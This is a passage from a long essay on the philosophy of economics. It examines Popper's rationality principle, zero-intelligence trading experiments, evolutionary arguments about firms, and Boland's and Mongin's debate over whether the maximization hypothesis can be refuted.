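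So far "the situation" has meant people's actual circumstances, except in the example where Richard missed a traffic light. On that reading, the principle has some content but is false, because people often misjudge their circumstances. Popper also used a weaker version, that people act appropriately to the situation *as they see it*, which he adopted to deal with cases that seemed to contradict the principle.

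One of Popper's examples was Winston Churchill's remark that wars are not won but only lost, through incompetence. Popper took this to mean that most war leaders misread their situation, not that they act senselessly given their reading of it. A historian explains a defeat by comparing the general's actual situation with the one he thought he was in. Popper likewise held that we can understand a madman's actions as appropriate to his beliefs, though the beliefs may be wildly mistaken and impossible to shake. He even credited Sigmund Freud with explaining a neurosis as the best escape a child could find from a situation the child did not understand.

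Koertge noticed that Popper widened the principle over time. Popper once applied it to sane people, who "as a rule act more or less rationally", but later extended it to the insane and weakened his claims about what anyone could be expected to do. In a note published with the full lecture, he acknowledged that he had used more than one version. He distinguished the situation as it was, as the person saw it, and as the person could have seen it, and perhaps ought to have. For Popper, irrationality was a gap between how someone saw the situation and how they ought to have seen it.

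The weaker version loses its content if the observer may supply whatever beliefs and aims would make the action appropriate. Suppose Richard walks in front of a bus. This was not appropriate if he wanted to cross safely and could see the bus. But if we add that he believed the bus would stop, wanted to impress a friend, or thought the bus was a hallucination, then he acted appropriately to the situation as he saw it. Merrilee Salmon, whom Miller discusses, objected that we can say of any action, however outlandish, that it seemed a good idea at the time. Peter Winch made a similar point about aims. A man playing chess against his boss may be trying to win, or he may be trying to please the boss by losing. An observer who can choose the aim afterwards can explain any move the man makes.

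Popper's praise of Freud is awkward for the same reason. He had earlier condemned Freud's theory because its supporters could use it to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who sacrifices his life to save the child. An observer who is free to choose each man's aims can also explain both with the weaker rationality principle.

Commentators disagree about whether the flustered driver refutes this version too. Lagueux thinks he does, and contrasts him with another of Popper's examples, a pedestrian who jumps back from a car and collides with a cyclist. The pedestrian acted appropriately to what he saw, because he had not seen the cyclist, whereas the driver can see that his car won't fit. Ostapiuk thinks the driver refutes only the stronger version, because nobody can show that a person acted against his own beliefs and preferences.

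They differ over what an observer may count as part of the situation. If the driver's only aim is to park, Lagueux is right. But Lagueux himself mentions that the driver may want to let off steam, or to show how absurd it is to try to park in such a badly run city. If we may add that aim just because it fits, the driver is no exception to the principle, and Popper loses the case he used to show that it is not a tautology.

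We can responsibly add aims and beliefs to an explanation if we test them, as the host did when he checked whether his guest was too polite to take the last apple. If the driver was protesting, he may complain to the city or tell his passengers so. A general's orders and letters may show what he believed about the enemy. Miller therefore argues that, at least in some cases, we have to ask people how they see their situation, though we need not take their answers at face value. This is a problem for Popper, who wanted to explain Richard's path, and the prices firms charge, without investigating anyone's state of mind.

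### Whether Popper broke his own rule

Popper had warned scientists against rescuing a theory by blaming something else whenever it failed. Koertge, Spiro Latsis and D. Wade Hands all found it hard to square that warning with his advice to protect the rationality principle, which he believed was false. Latsis collected Popper's descriptions of the principle and found the account obscure and unsatisfactory. Popper had variously called it nearly empty, plainly false and close to the truth, had denied that it was true a priori, and had said that it followed from a methodological rule. Hands concluded that there were in effect two Poppers, one for the natural sciences and one for the social sciences. Mark Blaug, who wanted economists to follow Popper's rule about falsification, complained that they praised it without practising it, and Popper's exemption for the rationality principle did not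 help Blaug's case.

Popper accepted some rescues of a theory but objected to those that nobody could test independently of the difficulty they removed. When Uranus departed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, they kept the laws and supposed that there was another planet. Popper approved because they could look for the planet, and they found Neptune. "Richard didn't notice the light" is also a legitimate rescue by that standard, because it can be tested independently.

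But astronomers later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also departed from their calculations. They looked for another planet, did not find one, and eventually gave up Newton's theory for Einstein's. Popper's policy rules out such a change of theory in the social sciences, because researchers must keep looking for a better account of the situation however many fail. Popper could fairly reply that he was not protecting the principle from refutation, since he had already declared it false. But engineers who still use Newton's theory, which is also false, know roughly where it stops working. Popper gave social scientists little help in finding where his principle stops working.

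Popper's defenders have read the principle in three main ways. Lagueux takes it as a generalization that is true in most cases and occasionally false. On his reading, the principle is an empirical statement, and strictly a refuted one, but Popper had practical reasons for keeping it. This removes the contradiction, because someone can consistently believe that a statement has exceptions and decide to work with it. However, Popper said the principle had "little or nothing to do" with the claim that people act rationally in most cases. Lagueux thinks Popper meant rationality in another sense, as a readiness to correct one's beliefs. But Popper introduces that sense only several pages later, so the explanation looks strained.

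Notturno instead treats the principle as a rule about what counts as a rational explanation. His example is NATO's decision not to admit Slovenia in 1997. Saying that madmen run NATO would not explain the decision, even if it were true. An explanation has to show how the decision made sense to the people who made it. Ostapiuk also thinks that this reading fits Popper's arguments best, although Popper rejected it and insisted that the principle was part of every testable social theory, or nearly every one. If the principle is only a rule for researchers, it asserts nothing, so it can't be a tautology, and it can't be used as evidence that people do act appropriately.

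The remaining reading is Miller's, and it takes the comparison with physics most seriously. Physicists idealize when they describe something as simpler than it is, such as a surface without friction. They abstract when they leave something out, such as the colour of a pendulum. Miller finds one idealization and two abstractions in Popper's principle:

- **The idealization.** People take the course best suited to their aims in the objective situation, as they would if nothing limited or distracted their thinking.
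- **Leaving out general knowledge and beliefs.** Richard's knowledge of Sanskrit has no effect on how he crosses the road.
- **Leaving out psychological motives.** These do affect what people do, but the model has no use for them once we have supposed that everyone thinks clearly. In the same way, a physicist who supposes that gas molecules exert no forces on one another can ignore their internal structure.

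On this reading, Popper could call the principle both false and close to the truth without saying how often people break it. Physicists start from a frictionless surface and then correct for friction, without claiming that most surfaces lack it. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper had similarly suggested modelling people as completely rational and then estimating how far their actual behaviour deviates.

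Ayala and Palacio-Vera report in *Some Reflections on Popper's Approach to Rationality and Its Implications* (2015) that Allen Oakley also accused Popper of slipping into the view that theories are only instruments for prediction. This view is associated with Friedman, and Popper had attacked it for years. Lagueux and Notturno both answer that Popper wanted the rationality principle for explanation, which seems right as a report of his intentions. But an explanation has to lead to something we can check if it is to be more than a plausible story, so Popper needs testable consequences as much as Friedman does.

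### When the departure from rationality is the thing to explain

Miller tests his own reading on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory. He uses a pair of choices to illustrate it. In one, you receive $200 and can then take another $100 for certain or a 50% chance of another $200. In the other, you receive $400 and must then give back $100 for certain or accept a 50% chance of giving back $200. The final amounts are the same in both:

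| | The certain option | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Start with $200 | $300 | $400 or $200, with equal chances |
| Start with $400 | $300 | $400 or $200, with equal chances |

Anyone who cares only about how much she ends up with, and is not indifferent between the two options, should choose the certain option both times or the gamble both times. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who take the certain gain in choices like these tend to gamble when they face a loss.

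We could restore consistency by counting "$300 after a gain" and "$300 after a loss" as different options. The same kind of relabelling worked for Ann, though here psychologists have evidence that people respond to the difference. Miller prefers to treat expected utility theory as the idealization and prospect theory as a correction to it, like adding air resistance to the model of a pendulum. Kahneman and Tversky's curve for the value people place on gains and losses is steeper for losses, because losing a given sum bothers people more than gaining it pleases them. This correction doesn't describe what any particular person is thinking, so Miller believes it leaves Popper's principle in place as the starting point.

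But in this example, by Miller's own account, the principle is reduced to the assumption that people would rather be rich than poor, or something like it. That assumption describes an aim, and Popper treated aims as part of the situation. The predictions that distinguish prospect theory from its rival come from the correction.

Miller concedes a more important limit, which is that the principle cannot explain why people weigh losses more heavily than gains. We cannot answer that they are acting appropriately, because the question is why they depart from appropriate action. We need psychology, or perhaps an evolutionary explanation. Popper thought that the psychological part of a social explanation was often trivial, but here it is the whole explanation, so the principle cannot be the basis of all the social sciences, as he hoped.

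### How economists answered the psychologists

Behavioural economists, who bring psychological findings into economics, used results like these to argue that people often fail to choose what is best for them. Ostapiuk examines mainstream economists' reply and asks whether Popper would have approved of it.

When critics said that people cannot process all the information they have, economists counted limited time, memory and calculating power as constraints, and held that people still did the best they could. When critics said that people were not selfish, economists widened "utility" to include whatever anyone cares about. In the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money between herself and a stranger who has no say, the player then maximizes her utility whether she gives money away or keeps it all. When critics pointed to heroin addicts who say they want to stop, economists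 replied that the immediate pleasure must have outweighed the later harm, or the addicts would not have taken the drug. Ostapiuk remarks that on this view an alcoholic is irrational only if he picks up apple juice by mistake when he wanted vodka.

These replies follow Popper's advice closely. Each revises the account of the person's constraints or aims and leaves the principle alone. Ostapiuk therefore judges them by whether the revised theories led to anything testable, rather than condemning them merely for protecting an assumption. He concludes that in the cases he examined they did not, because economists could work out what gave people utility only after seeing how those people behaved. He grants that economists redefined utility partly to solve difficulties of their own, not solely to escape criticism. But their claims, which could once have been refuted, no longer could be. Popper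 had hoped for the opposite, as when atomism began as metaphysics and became a testable theory.

Ostapiuk doubts, however, that Popper would have joined the behavioural economists. Popper would have liked their readiness to criticize, but objected to basing social science on psychology.

The criticism is convincing against the bare claim that everybody maximizes something, the assumption Ostapiuk says has not changed, but less so against particular models that contain it. An economist might use one dictator game to estimate how much a player cares about strangers, then use that estimate to predict what she will do when giving becomes more expensive. His prediction may be wrong. If he then simply makes a new estimate after every game, he is doing what Ostapiuk describes.

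## Predictions that come from constraints and selection

Popper put nearly all the testable content of an explanation into the description of the situation, and used the rationality principle only to derive behavior from that description. Some of what economists predict follows from the situation even if people choose at random. Becker showed this in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) for one of their most useful predictions, that people buy less of a good when its price rises.

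### Buyers who throw dice

Critics had argued that households act on impulse or habit and do not maximize anything. Becker supposed that the critics were right and worked out what such households would buy.

Suppose each household has an income of 100 to spend on coffee and bread, which both cost 1 per unit. An impulsive household spends everything and picks its basket at random, with every point on its budget line equally likely. The average over many households will be close to the midpoint, which is 50 units of each good. If the price of coffee rises to 2, no household can buy more than 50 units of coffee, and the average falls to 25. With income *I* and coffee price *p*, the average purchase of coffee is *I*/(2*p*), so households spend half their income on coffee on average, whatever its price.

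The price rise also makes these households poorer, which could explain the fall, so Becker gave them enough extra income to afford the old average basket. That takes a total income of 150 at the new prices. The midpoint of the new budget line is then 37.5 units of coffee and 75 of bread, so average coffee consumption still falls. Becker thus derived the prediction about compensated price changes, which had looked like the theory's firmest, from households that did not consult preferences.

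Households that buy out of habit give a similar result. Suppose they start evenly spread along the old budget line and keep buying the same basket whenever they can. After the compensated price rise, only households that bought up to 50 units of coffee can still afford their old basket. The others used to buy 75 units on average, and 75 is now the most anyone can afford, so their average cannot rise whatever rule they follow. If they end up on average at the midpoint of the new line, average purchases across all households fall from 50 units to 31.25.

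Becker concluded that downward-sloping demand curves, which economists usually cited as evidence that households are rational, are equally consistent with irrational households. He thought he had defended the theorems of economics without defending the rationality of individuals.

Records of single households could still distinguish impulsive households from maximizers. In the compensated example, an impulsive household violates WARP, as Hodgson's compensated buyer would, if it buys less than 50 units of coffee at the old price and more than 50 at the new one. The chance of this is 1/2 × 1/3, or one in six. Maximizers with a single best basket on each budget would never do it.

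The assumption that households choose at random also predicts the direction of a change in purchases more reliably than the amounts purchased. If households chose this way, they would spend as much on salt as on rent. To explain why they don't, an economist has to bring in tastes, habits or needs.

### Who changes the price?

Israel Kirzner, an economist in Mises's tradition, objected that Becker had removed rationality from only one side of the market. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) summarizes his argument that Becker's consumers take prices as given, so somebody else has to set them, presumably firms that notice price changes and respond rationally. A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price, but not how the market reaches the price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Kirzner thought that reaching this price required people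 who notice unsold stock or disappointed customers and change their plans.

Becker replied in 1963 that constraints operate here too. If coffee is too cheap, there is not enough to go round, and some buyers must go without whether they are rational or not. This is true, but a buyer who finds the shelf empty might go home instead of offering more money, so whether the price moves in the right direction still depends on how buyers respond to the shortage.

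Thirty years later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder gave traders an exact rule for what to do next. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the idea came from a course in which his students wrote trading programs and asked him to enter one. He and Gode wrote a single line of code that generated prices at random, and it did so well that they spent months looking for a bug.

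Their markets had six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer knew privately what a unit was worth to her, and each seller what it would cost him to supply. Buyers called out bids and sellers called out asking prices, and a trade took place when a bid met an asking price. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and a market's efficiency is the total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports the results:

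| Traders | How they named prices | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | As they saw fit | About 99% |
| Random traders who could not trade at a loss | Buyers at random up to the unit's value, sellers at random from its cost up to 200 | About 99% |
| Random traders who could | At random from 1 to 200 | Roughly 90% at best |

Avoiding losses is not enough to explain the 99% efficiency. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro 2009) gives an example in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest total gain, 15, comes from trading three units, pairing 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5. If the traders instead paired 10 with 9, 8 with 7 and so on down the list, nobody would lose, but the total gain would be only 5, an efficiency of 33%.

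The auction rules make that outcome unlikely. A buyer who values a unit at 10 draws her bids from a wider range than one who values it at 4, so her bids tend to be higher, and sellers can trade only with the highest current bidder. Sellers with low costs also tend to make the lowest offers. The people who have most to gain from trading therefore usually trade first, without anyone intending it.

### How much intelligence is left in the random traders

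Gode and Sunder regarded the ban on trading at a loss as part of the market's discipline, like a budget constraint. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market could enforce it. A buyer who brings $100 to an auction for something worth $60 to her can afford to bid $90, and the organizers cannot know that she shouldn't. If she never bids that much, it is because she declines trades that would leave her worse off, which is a modest kind of rationality.

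I find their reply convincing, but it doesn't undermine the main comparison. The gap between the two groups of random traders shows how much this modest rationality contributes. The business students were intelligent and ambitious, but their total gains were no higher than those of random traders who merely avoided losses.

Prices, however, varied much more among random traders than among people. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. People settle on a price, while random traders' prices vary as widely at the start of each new period as they did at the start of the last.

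Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that the average price of random trades comes close to the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand, only when supply and demand are roughly symmetric. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, explains that the prices of these trades scatter over the range where bids and asking prices overlap, so their average matches the equilibrium price only if they scatter evenly on both sides of it.

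Suppose, as an extreme case, that many sellers can each supply a unit at a cost of 50, and a few buyers each value one at 150. Competing sellers would undercut one another until the price was about 50. Sellers who ask random prices, but never less than their cost, usually ask more than 50, so the average price must be higher. Each trade yields a total gain of 100 at any price between 50 and 150, so efficiency does not suffer, but the sellers receive money that the buyers would have kept under competition.

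Cliff and Bruten came much closer to human prices by giving their traders a simple form of learning. Learning can also improve efficiency. Gode and Sunder's random traders could keep drawing new prices until somebody traded. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without these repeated draws, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the outcome efficient, and learning helps a great deal. Kirzner was therefore partly right, because markets need some people who respond to what happens, though those people need not maximize.

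### Firms that survive

Armen Alchian had argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists could often ignore the motives of firms too. Managers cannot foresee the results of their decisions, so "maximize profits" is not a clear guide to action. But firms that keep losing money go out of business. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Someone who knew which road had petrol could predict where travellers would still be moving, without knowing why any of them had chosen it. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, the travellers still moving would be on that road, even though nobody had changed route.

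Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in his 1953 essay. He argued that whatever determines a firm's behaviour, even habit or chance, the firm will prosper and grow if it acts as a maximizer of returns would, and lose resources if it doesn't. He took this as a reason to treat firms as maximizers. Alchian had required only that surviving firms make a profit, not the largest profit possible. Becker sided with the weaker claim. He thought it was easy to find counterexamples to the idea that surviving firms must act like maximizers, and held that the threat of closure limits a firm's choices much as a budget limits a household's. For example, two bakeries in a remote town could both waste flour for decades and stay open.

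To get from survival to anything like maximization, an economist needs four things:

- **Variation.** If no baker has thought of a better oven, bankruptcies will not produce one.
- **Persistence.** Firms must go on doing what made them successful, or others must copy it.
- **A stable environment.** What paid last year must go on paying for long enough that the firms doing it outgrow the rest.
- **A specified quantity on which survival depends.** If "fittest" just means "whatever survived", we are back with Macaulay's truism.

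Selection can make an industry more efficient even if chance decides what each firm does at first, as it did for Alchian's travellers, but the firms then have to stick to what they do. Sidney Winter criticised Friedman on this point in 1964. Suppose there are 1,000 bakeries, half of them with wasteful ovens, and half of the wasteful ones close each year. If every bakery keeps its oven, after five years about 16 wasteful bakeries remain beside 500 economical ones, so 97% of the survivors look well managed. If instead each bakery chooses its type of oven afresh every January by tossing a coin, wasteful bakeries close at the same rate, but half of the survivors start the next year with wasteful ovens. After five years more than 700 bakeries have closed, and the rest are no more efficient than at the beginning.

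Survival may also depend on a different quantity from the one the economist has in mind. Suppose gamblers can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, doubling their stake on heads and losing it on tails. A gambler who maximizes expected returns stakes everything on every toss, since each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2. After ten tosses she has a 0.6% chance of having any money left. Most of the gamblers still playing will be cautious ones who staked only a fraction of their money on each toss. They were not maximizing expected returns, the quantity Friedman said firms maximize.

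Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, found it paradoxical that economists borrowed from biology only where motivation makes no difference (quoted in Liberty Fund 2017). A baker who sees her neighbour's bakery close can buy a new oven before hers closes too. Her response may help good ovens spread faster, but an economist who uses it to explain their spread is relying on the baker's motives again.

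Selection gives even less support to the claim that households maximize utility. A family that spends its money foolishly does not usually drop out of the market for coffee, and no one's survival depends on utility in the modern sense. People who expect competition to make AI systems coherent face the same difficulty.

### What economists add to maximization

When wages rise, a person who maximizes utility may work more hours, because each hour pays more, or fewer, because she can earn what she needs sooner. To predict which, an economist has to add an auxiliary assumption about what people want, know or can do. In 1986 Herbert Simon and Kenneth Arrow both argued that most of the content of economic theories comes from such assumptions.

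Simon's *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* compares two explanations of booms and slumps. In John Maynard Keynes's theory, workers confuse a change in their money wages with a change in what those wages will buy. In Robert Lucas's theory, business owners mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product. Both theories otherwise assume that people pursue their interests sensibly, and both attribute the business cycle to the mistake. They differ on who makes the mistake, which reasoning about maximization cannot settle. Simon wanted economists to find out what workers and owners actually believe.

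In *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System*, Arrow was particularly suspicious of the assumption that everybody has the same preferences. Economists often add it to get definite results, but people trade largely because they differ. Without an added assumption of some kind, maximization implies very little about markets. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that if economists assume only that each consumer maximizes, and leave tastes and possessions open, almost any pattern of total demand is possible, subject to a few accounting conditions. Tubaro discusses this result alongside Gode and Sunder's experiment because together they suggest that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly markets.

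Arrow also sketched a theory of demand without utility maximization. In it, people respond to a price change by moving to the affordable basket closest to their old one. He acknowledged that this involves some optimizing, because people make the smallest change they can, but nobody consults a ranking of baskets.

A household with an income of 100 buys 60 units of coffee and 40 of bread at a price of 1 each. If the price of coffee rises to 2 and the household switches to the closest basket it can afford, measured in a straight line, it buys 36 of coffee and 28 of bread. Its coffee purchases fall, as an economist who believed in maximization would expect. If the price of coffee then returns to 1, the household moves to the closest basket on its old budget line, which is 54 of coffee and 46 of bread. A maximizer with unchanged tastes and a single best basket would have gone back to 60 and 40.

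## Boland's argument that maximization is irrefutable but not a tautology

Arrow's household always changed its purchases as little as it could, and did not buy coffee as a maximizer with fixed tastes would. Someone could still say that it was maximizing closeness to its previous basket. Lawrence Boland, an economist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, argued in *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1981) that critics could never rule out a reply of this kind. He revised the argument for the first chapter of *The Principles of Economics* (1992). By "neoclassical" he meant the mainstream economics that explains prices and purchases by the choices of maximizing individuals.

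Boland held that the maximization hypothesis may be false but can never be shown to be false, and that it is still not a tautology. Many readers took the paper as a defence of maximization, and Herbert Simon often told him he was wrong. Boland answered that he had only examined the existing criticisms and found that they failed. The same thing had happened in 1979, when he rejected the published critiques of Friedman's 1953 essay and readers assumed that he was on Friedman's side.

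### Boland's answers to Shackle, Simon and Leibenstein

Boland starts from a point that economists on both sides accept, which is that if a shopper buys the amount of coffee that maximizes her utility, buying slightly more or less would not make her better off. A critic who grants this can still argue that people can't maximize, or that they can but don't. Boland thought these were the only direct criticisms available.

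George Shackle, an English economist who wrote about uncertainty, argued that people are unable to maximize utility. To choose the best option deliberately, a person would need all the relevant information, and nobody can have that, least of all about the future. Boland replied that Shackle was assuming that people know only what they can prove from observation, when a belief can be true without proof. A shopper who guesses that the market stall sells the best coffee in town may be right, although she has never tried the other shops. Boland added that she only has to believe she is right, and she will then stick to her choice unless she likes testing her own theories.

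Boland's point about proof is sound, but his other answer defends maximization only by weakening it. A shopper who is wrong about the stall, like Popper's general who misread his situation, does the best she can given her beliefs but doesn't get the best coffee. To predict that she will get it, an economist has to assume she knows what Shackle said she could not know.

Simon and Harvey Leibenstein argued that people often do not maximize. Simon thought they settle for an option that is good enough. Leibenstein pointed out that the people who make a firm's decisions may want something other than its profit, and he proposed a theory in which maximizing would be a special case. Boland asked how they could know that people were not maximizing, since people's reports of their own decisions are unreliable and nobody can directly observe how a decision is made. He also doubted that settling for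 good enough was always an alternative to maximizing. Some economists say that people settle because collecting more information would cost too much, but people who settle for that reason are minimizing a cost, which is a form of maximizing.

An economist can also test maximization through its consequences. Boland's example is the Slutsky theorem, which separates the effect of a change in relative prices from the effect of the buyer becoming poorer. When the price of coffee rises, the change in relative prices never leads a utility maximizer to buy more coffee. So if she buys more coffee when her income rises, she should buy less when its price rises. If she buys more in both cases, she is not maximizing utility. Boland admitted that such a test is logically possible, but he thought the circumstances of real households were too complicated for the result to be beyond question.

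Boland had given a more general reason for doubt in *Positive Economics as Optimistic Conventionalism*, a chapter of his 1982 book *The Foundations of Economic Method*. Economists test a theory by building a model of it, which requires added assumptions, such as that coffee purchases fall in a straight line as the price rises. If the model's predictions fail, that assumption may be wrong rather than the theory. Boland argued that economists would have to refute every model of the theory to refute the theory itself, and they can always build another model.

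### "There is something they maximize"

Boland further argued that even proof that a consumer does not maximize utility, or that a firm does not maximize profit, would not refute the hypothesis, because its defenders are not committed to utility or profit in particular. "Properly stated", he wrote, the premise is "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize."

Suppose a critic of the maximization hypothesis shows that a publisher turns down books that would have made money. A defender can reply that the publisher may be maximizing prestige. If the critic rules that out, the publisher may still be maximizing sales, or any of endless mixtures of sales and prestige. The defender doesn't have to say which. But the critic has to rule out every possibility, which amounts to proving that there is nothing the publisher maximizes.

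| To show that the hypothesis is | One would have to | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| True | Find something that each decision-maker maximizes | There is always another decision-maker to examine |
| False | Find one decision-maker and rule out everything she might be maximizing | There is always another candidate to rule out |

Boland concluded from this argument that Simon's and Leibenstein's denial of the maximization hypothesis was no more testable than the hypothesis itself. If nobody can verify that a particular consumer maximizes nothing, then nobody can verify their claim that such consumers are common.

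Mongin traces the logic to the philosopher John Watkins, who in two articles of 1957 and 1958 called statements of the form "for every... there is..." "all-and-some" statements and held that they can be neither proved nor refuted. Besides the melting points of metals, a standard example is "for every metal there is some acid that will dissolve it". Watkins wanted to describe statements that lie between the truths of logic and the hypotheses of science, such as atomism. He applied his rule only where the search has no limit, since anyone can check whether a metal melts between 80°C and 80.5°C, or whether there is a solvent for it in the next room.

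### Tautologies, and assumptions that economists do not question

Boland thought critics were mistaken to conclude, as they often did, that an untestable hypothesis must be a tautology. "I am here or I am not here" is a tautology because it is true whoever "I" refers to and wherever "here" is, so we cannot conceive of a counterexample. But we can conceive of a person who maximizes nothing, even if we could never prove that we had met one. In his 1982 book, Boland gave a simpler example of an irrefutable statement that is not a tautology, "There will be a revolution after 1984". It may be false, since there may never be another revolution, but nobody could refute it, because however long we wait, one may still come. Samuelson had wanted economists to derive hypotheses that evidence could conceivably refute. Boland replied that a statement avoids being a tautology as long as it could be false.

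Boland did think that economists should avoid tautologies, because someone who offers an explanation that cannot be false risks nothing. He also thought they could easily produce one by accident. An economist might say that every demand curve slopes downward, and that a curve which doesn't is not a genuine demand curve. Or the economist might stop claiming that a consumer has chosen the best of all possible baskets, and claim only that she has chosen the best in the neighbourhood of her choice. This argument is circular if the economist draws the boundary of the neighbourhood wherever the claim stops being true. In the same way, every hiker standing on a bump is at the highest point in her area if we say that her area ends where the ground stops falling.

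Boland called the maximization hypothesis metaphysical instead. In his usage, a statement is a tautology because of its form, no matter how carefully it is used, and metaphysical because researchers in a programme put it beyond question. He imagined the assumptions of a programme ranked by how readily researchers would give them up, with the metaphysical ones last. In the second edition of *The Foundations of Economic Method* (2003), he wrote that when a model of a consumer doesn't fit the data, the last thing a neoclassical economist will doubt is that the consumer was maximizing. The economist looks for another model in which the consumer was maximizing. Boland did not mean this as a criticism. He thought that every science has to take something for granted, since nobody can explain everything at once. Many psychologists, for example, never question that there are emotions.

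Boland thus has two reasons for calling maximization metaphysical, and neither implies the other. A statement's form may make it impossible to refute, even if researchers would be willing to give it up. Researchers may also refuse to question a statement that evidence could refute, or even one they believe to be false, as Popper did with the rationality principle. If economists just refuse to question maximization, critics may be wasting their time, but only because economists won't listen. Boland partly admits this when he says that any problem lies in the attitude of neoclassical economists, and he advises critics to build a rival theory without maximization and see whether it fits the data better. His claim that criticism must fail as a matter of logic therefore depends entirely on the words "there is something".

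### Maximizing "glitch"

In 1983, Bruce Caldwell published a comment on Boland's paper. He agreed that the hypothesis was untestable but thought Boland had given the wrong reason. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, he objected that Boland did not specify what people maximize, so economists might as well claim that people maximize "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is.

Boland replied in the same journal that year and kept his logical argument in the 1992 chapter. But his later wording is closer to Caldwell's view. In 1992 he called the hypothesis an "incomplete" all-and-some statement. In 2003 he wrote that it is conceivably false, "particularly" when economists also specify what people are supposed to be maximizing.

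Dasgupta and colleagues deny that it matters what glitch is. To see why, suppose that every drink contains a fixed amount of glitch and that Ann always takes the drink with more of it. She takes coffee over tea, tea over water and water over coffee, so coffee would have to contain more glitch than itself, which is impossible. We can therefore refute the claim that she maximizes glitch without knowing what glitch is.

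We did have to assume that each kind of drink has a fixed amount of glitch. If the amount in a cup of coffee can change from day to day, or if glitch is a property of a whole week of drinks, Ann's choices don't refute the claim that she maximizes it. Caldwell was right that Boland's "something" leaves too much open. But economists only have to specify which things the quantity ranks, and they can do this without saying what the quantity is.

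### How three observations can rule out every utility function

In 1986, Mongin used a cycle of choices to show that Watkins's rule, as Boland applied it, is false. He took Boland's "something" to be a utility function and restated the hypothesis as the claim that for every consumer there is a continuous function *V* that represents her preferences among baskets of goods. Because this is an all-and-some statement with no limit on the number of consumers or functions, Boland's reasoning implies that no observation could refute it.

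But suppose that a consumer strictly prefers basket α to basket β, considers β at least as good as γ, and considers γ at least as good as α. If *V* represents her preferences, then

*V*(α) > *V*(β)

*V*(β) ≥ *V*(γ)

*V*(γ) ≥ *V*(α).

Together these imply that *V*(α) is greater than itself, which is impossible. Three facts about one consumer therefore rule out every possible *V*, including functions nobody has thought of.

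The publisher's critic seemed to face an endless search because he was eliminating candidates one at a time. He could rule them all out at once by finding something that every candidate implies and observing that it is false. Economists can do this for preferences. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) proves that if any preference relation fits a person's choices, then the relation that an observer can read directly from those choices also fits them, so if that relation doesn't fit, none does. The same reasoning answers Boland's argument about models. Economists can build endless models of a consumer with one fixed ranking of baskets, but all of them exclude Mongin's cycle, so observing a single cycle would refute them all.

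Mongin also discusses an example that Simon gave in 1985. A scientist proposes that one measured quantity is always the same multiple of another, so there is a number *k* such that *y* = *kx* in every observation. If *y* is 2 when *x* is 1, and 5 when *x* is 2, then *k* would have to be both 2 and 2.5. These two observations refute the proposal, although there are infinitely many values of *k* that nobody tried. If the scientist says instead that for every observation there is some *k* such that *y* = *kx*, no observation can refute this claim as long as *x* isn't zero, because *k* can be *y*/*x*.

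Word order matters in the same way for maximization, so Ann's choices could refute the claim that one ranking fits them all, but not the claim that each choice fits some ranking.

Watkins's rule seems right about acids and wrong about utility functions, and Simon traced the difference to the kind of thing that is supposed to exist. We might come across an acid or a unicorn, so there may always be one where we haven't looked. The number *k* and the function *V* are theoretical terms, which nobody expects to come across. Scientists introduce them to describe a pattern in what they observe, so the observations can show that there is no such pattern. But a claim isn't refutable just because it uses a theoretical term, as the worthless version of Simon's example shows.

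Mongin preferred an explanation from logic. An economist can replace the claim that every consumer has some function *V* with a claim about a named function, *U*(*c*, *x*), the utility of basket *x* to consumer *c*. The new claim is that any consumer *c* considers *x* at least as good as *y* exactly when *U*(*c*, *x*) ≥ *U*(*c*, *y*). This is a universal statement, like "all swans are white", because it no longer contains the words "there is". A theorem proved in 1967 shows that, in simpler cases, such rewording doesn't change a theory's consequences, and Mongin extended the method to all-and-some statements. He concluded that Watkins's rule could still hold for statements about individual things, such as metals and acids, but not for statements about functions.

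His counterexample requires at least one strict preference, and a choice alone does not reveal a strict preference. A defender can still explain Ann's cycle with a constant utility function, so a critic needs further evidence that she cares which drink she gets.

The other limit is that some implications of "there is a utility function" really are untestable. Mongin himself says that continuity is untestable, because no finite number of observations could contradict it. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) reaches a similar result for separability, a condition that economists use to prove that a utility function exists. Consider the buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if both qualities vary continuously, no utility function represents it. No list of her purchases could reveal this, because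 the list would be finite, and anyone can assign numbers to a finite list of cars that match her ranking. Boland's conclusion is therefore correct for the step from an ordering to a utility function, but not for the ordering itself, which is what economists and their critics were arguing about.

In a note to the 1992 chapter, Boland cites Mongin and concedes that the statement is irrefutable because it is incomplete, and that economists may get something refutable by completing it, for example by adding that the function is differentiable, transitive or reflexive. Of these properties, transitivity is the one that helps make the statement refutable. Mongin had explained that no finite set of observations could contradict differentiability, and that it is hard to give reflexivity any empirical meaning, since it requires only that each option be at least as good as itself.

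### What Ann is choosing between

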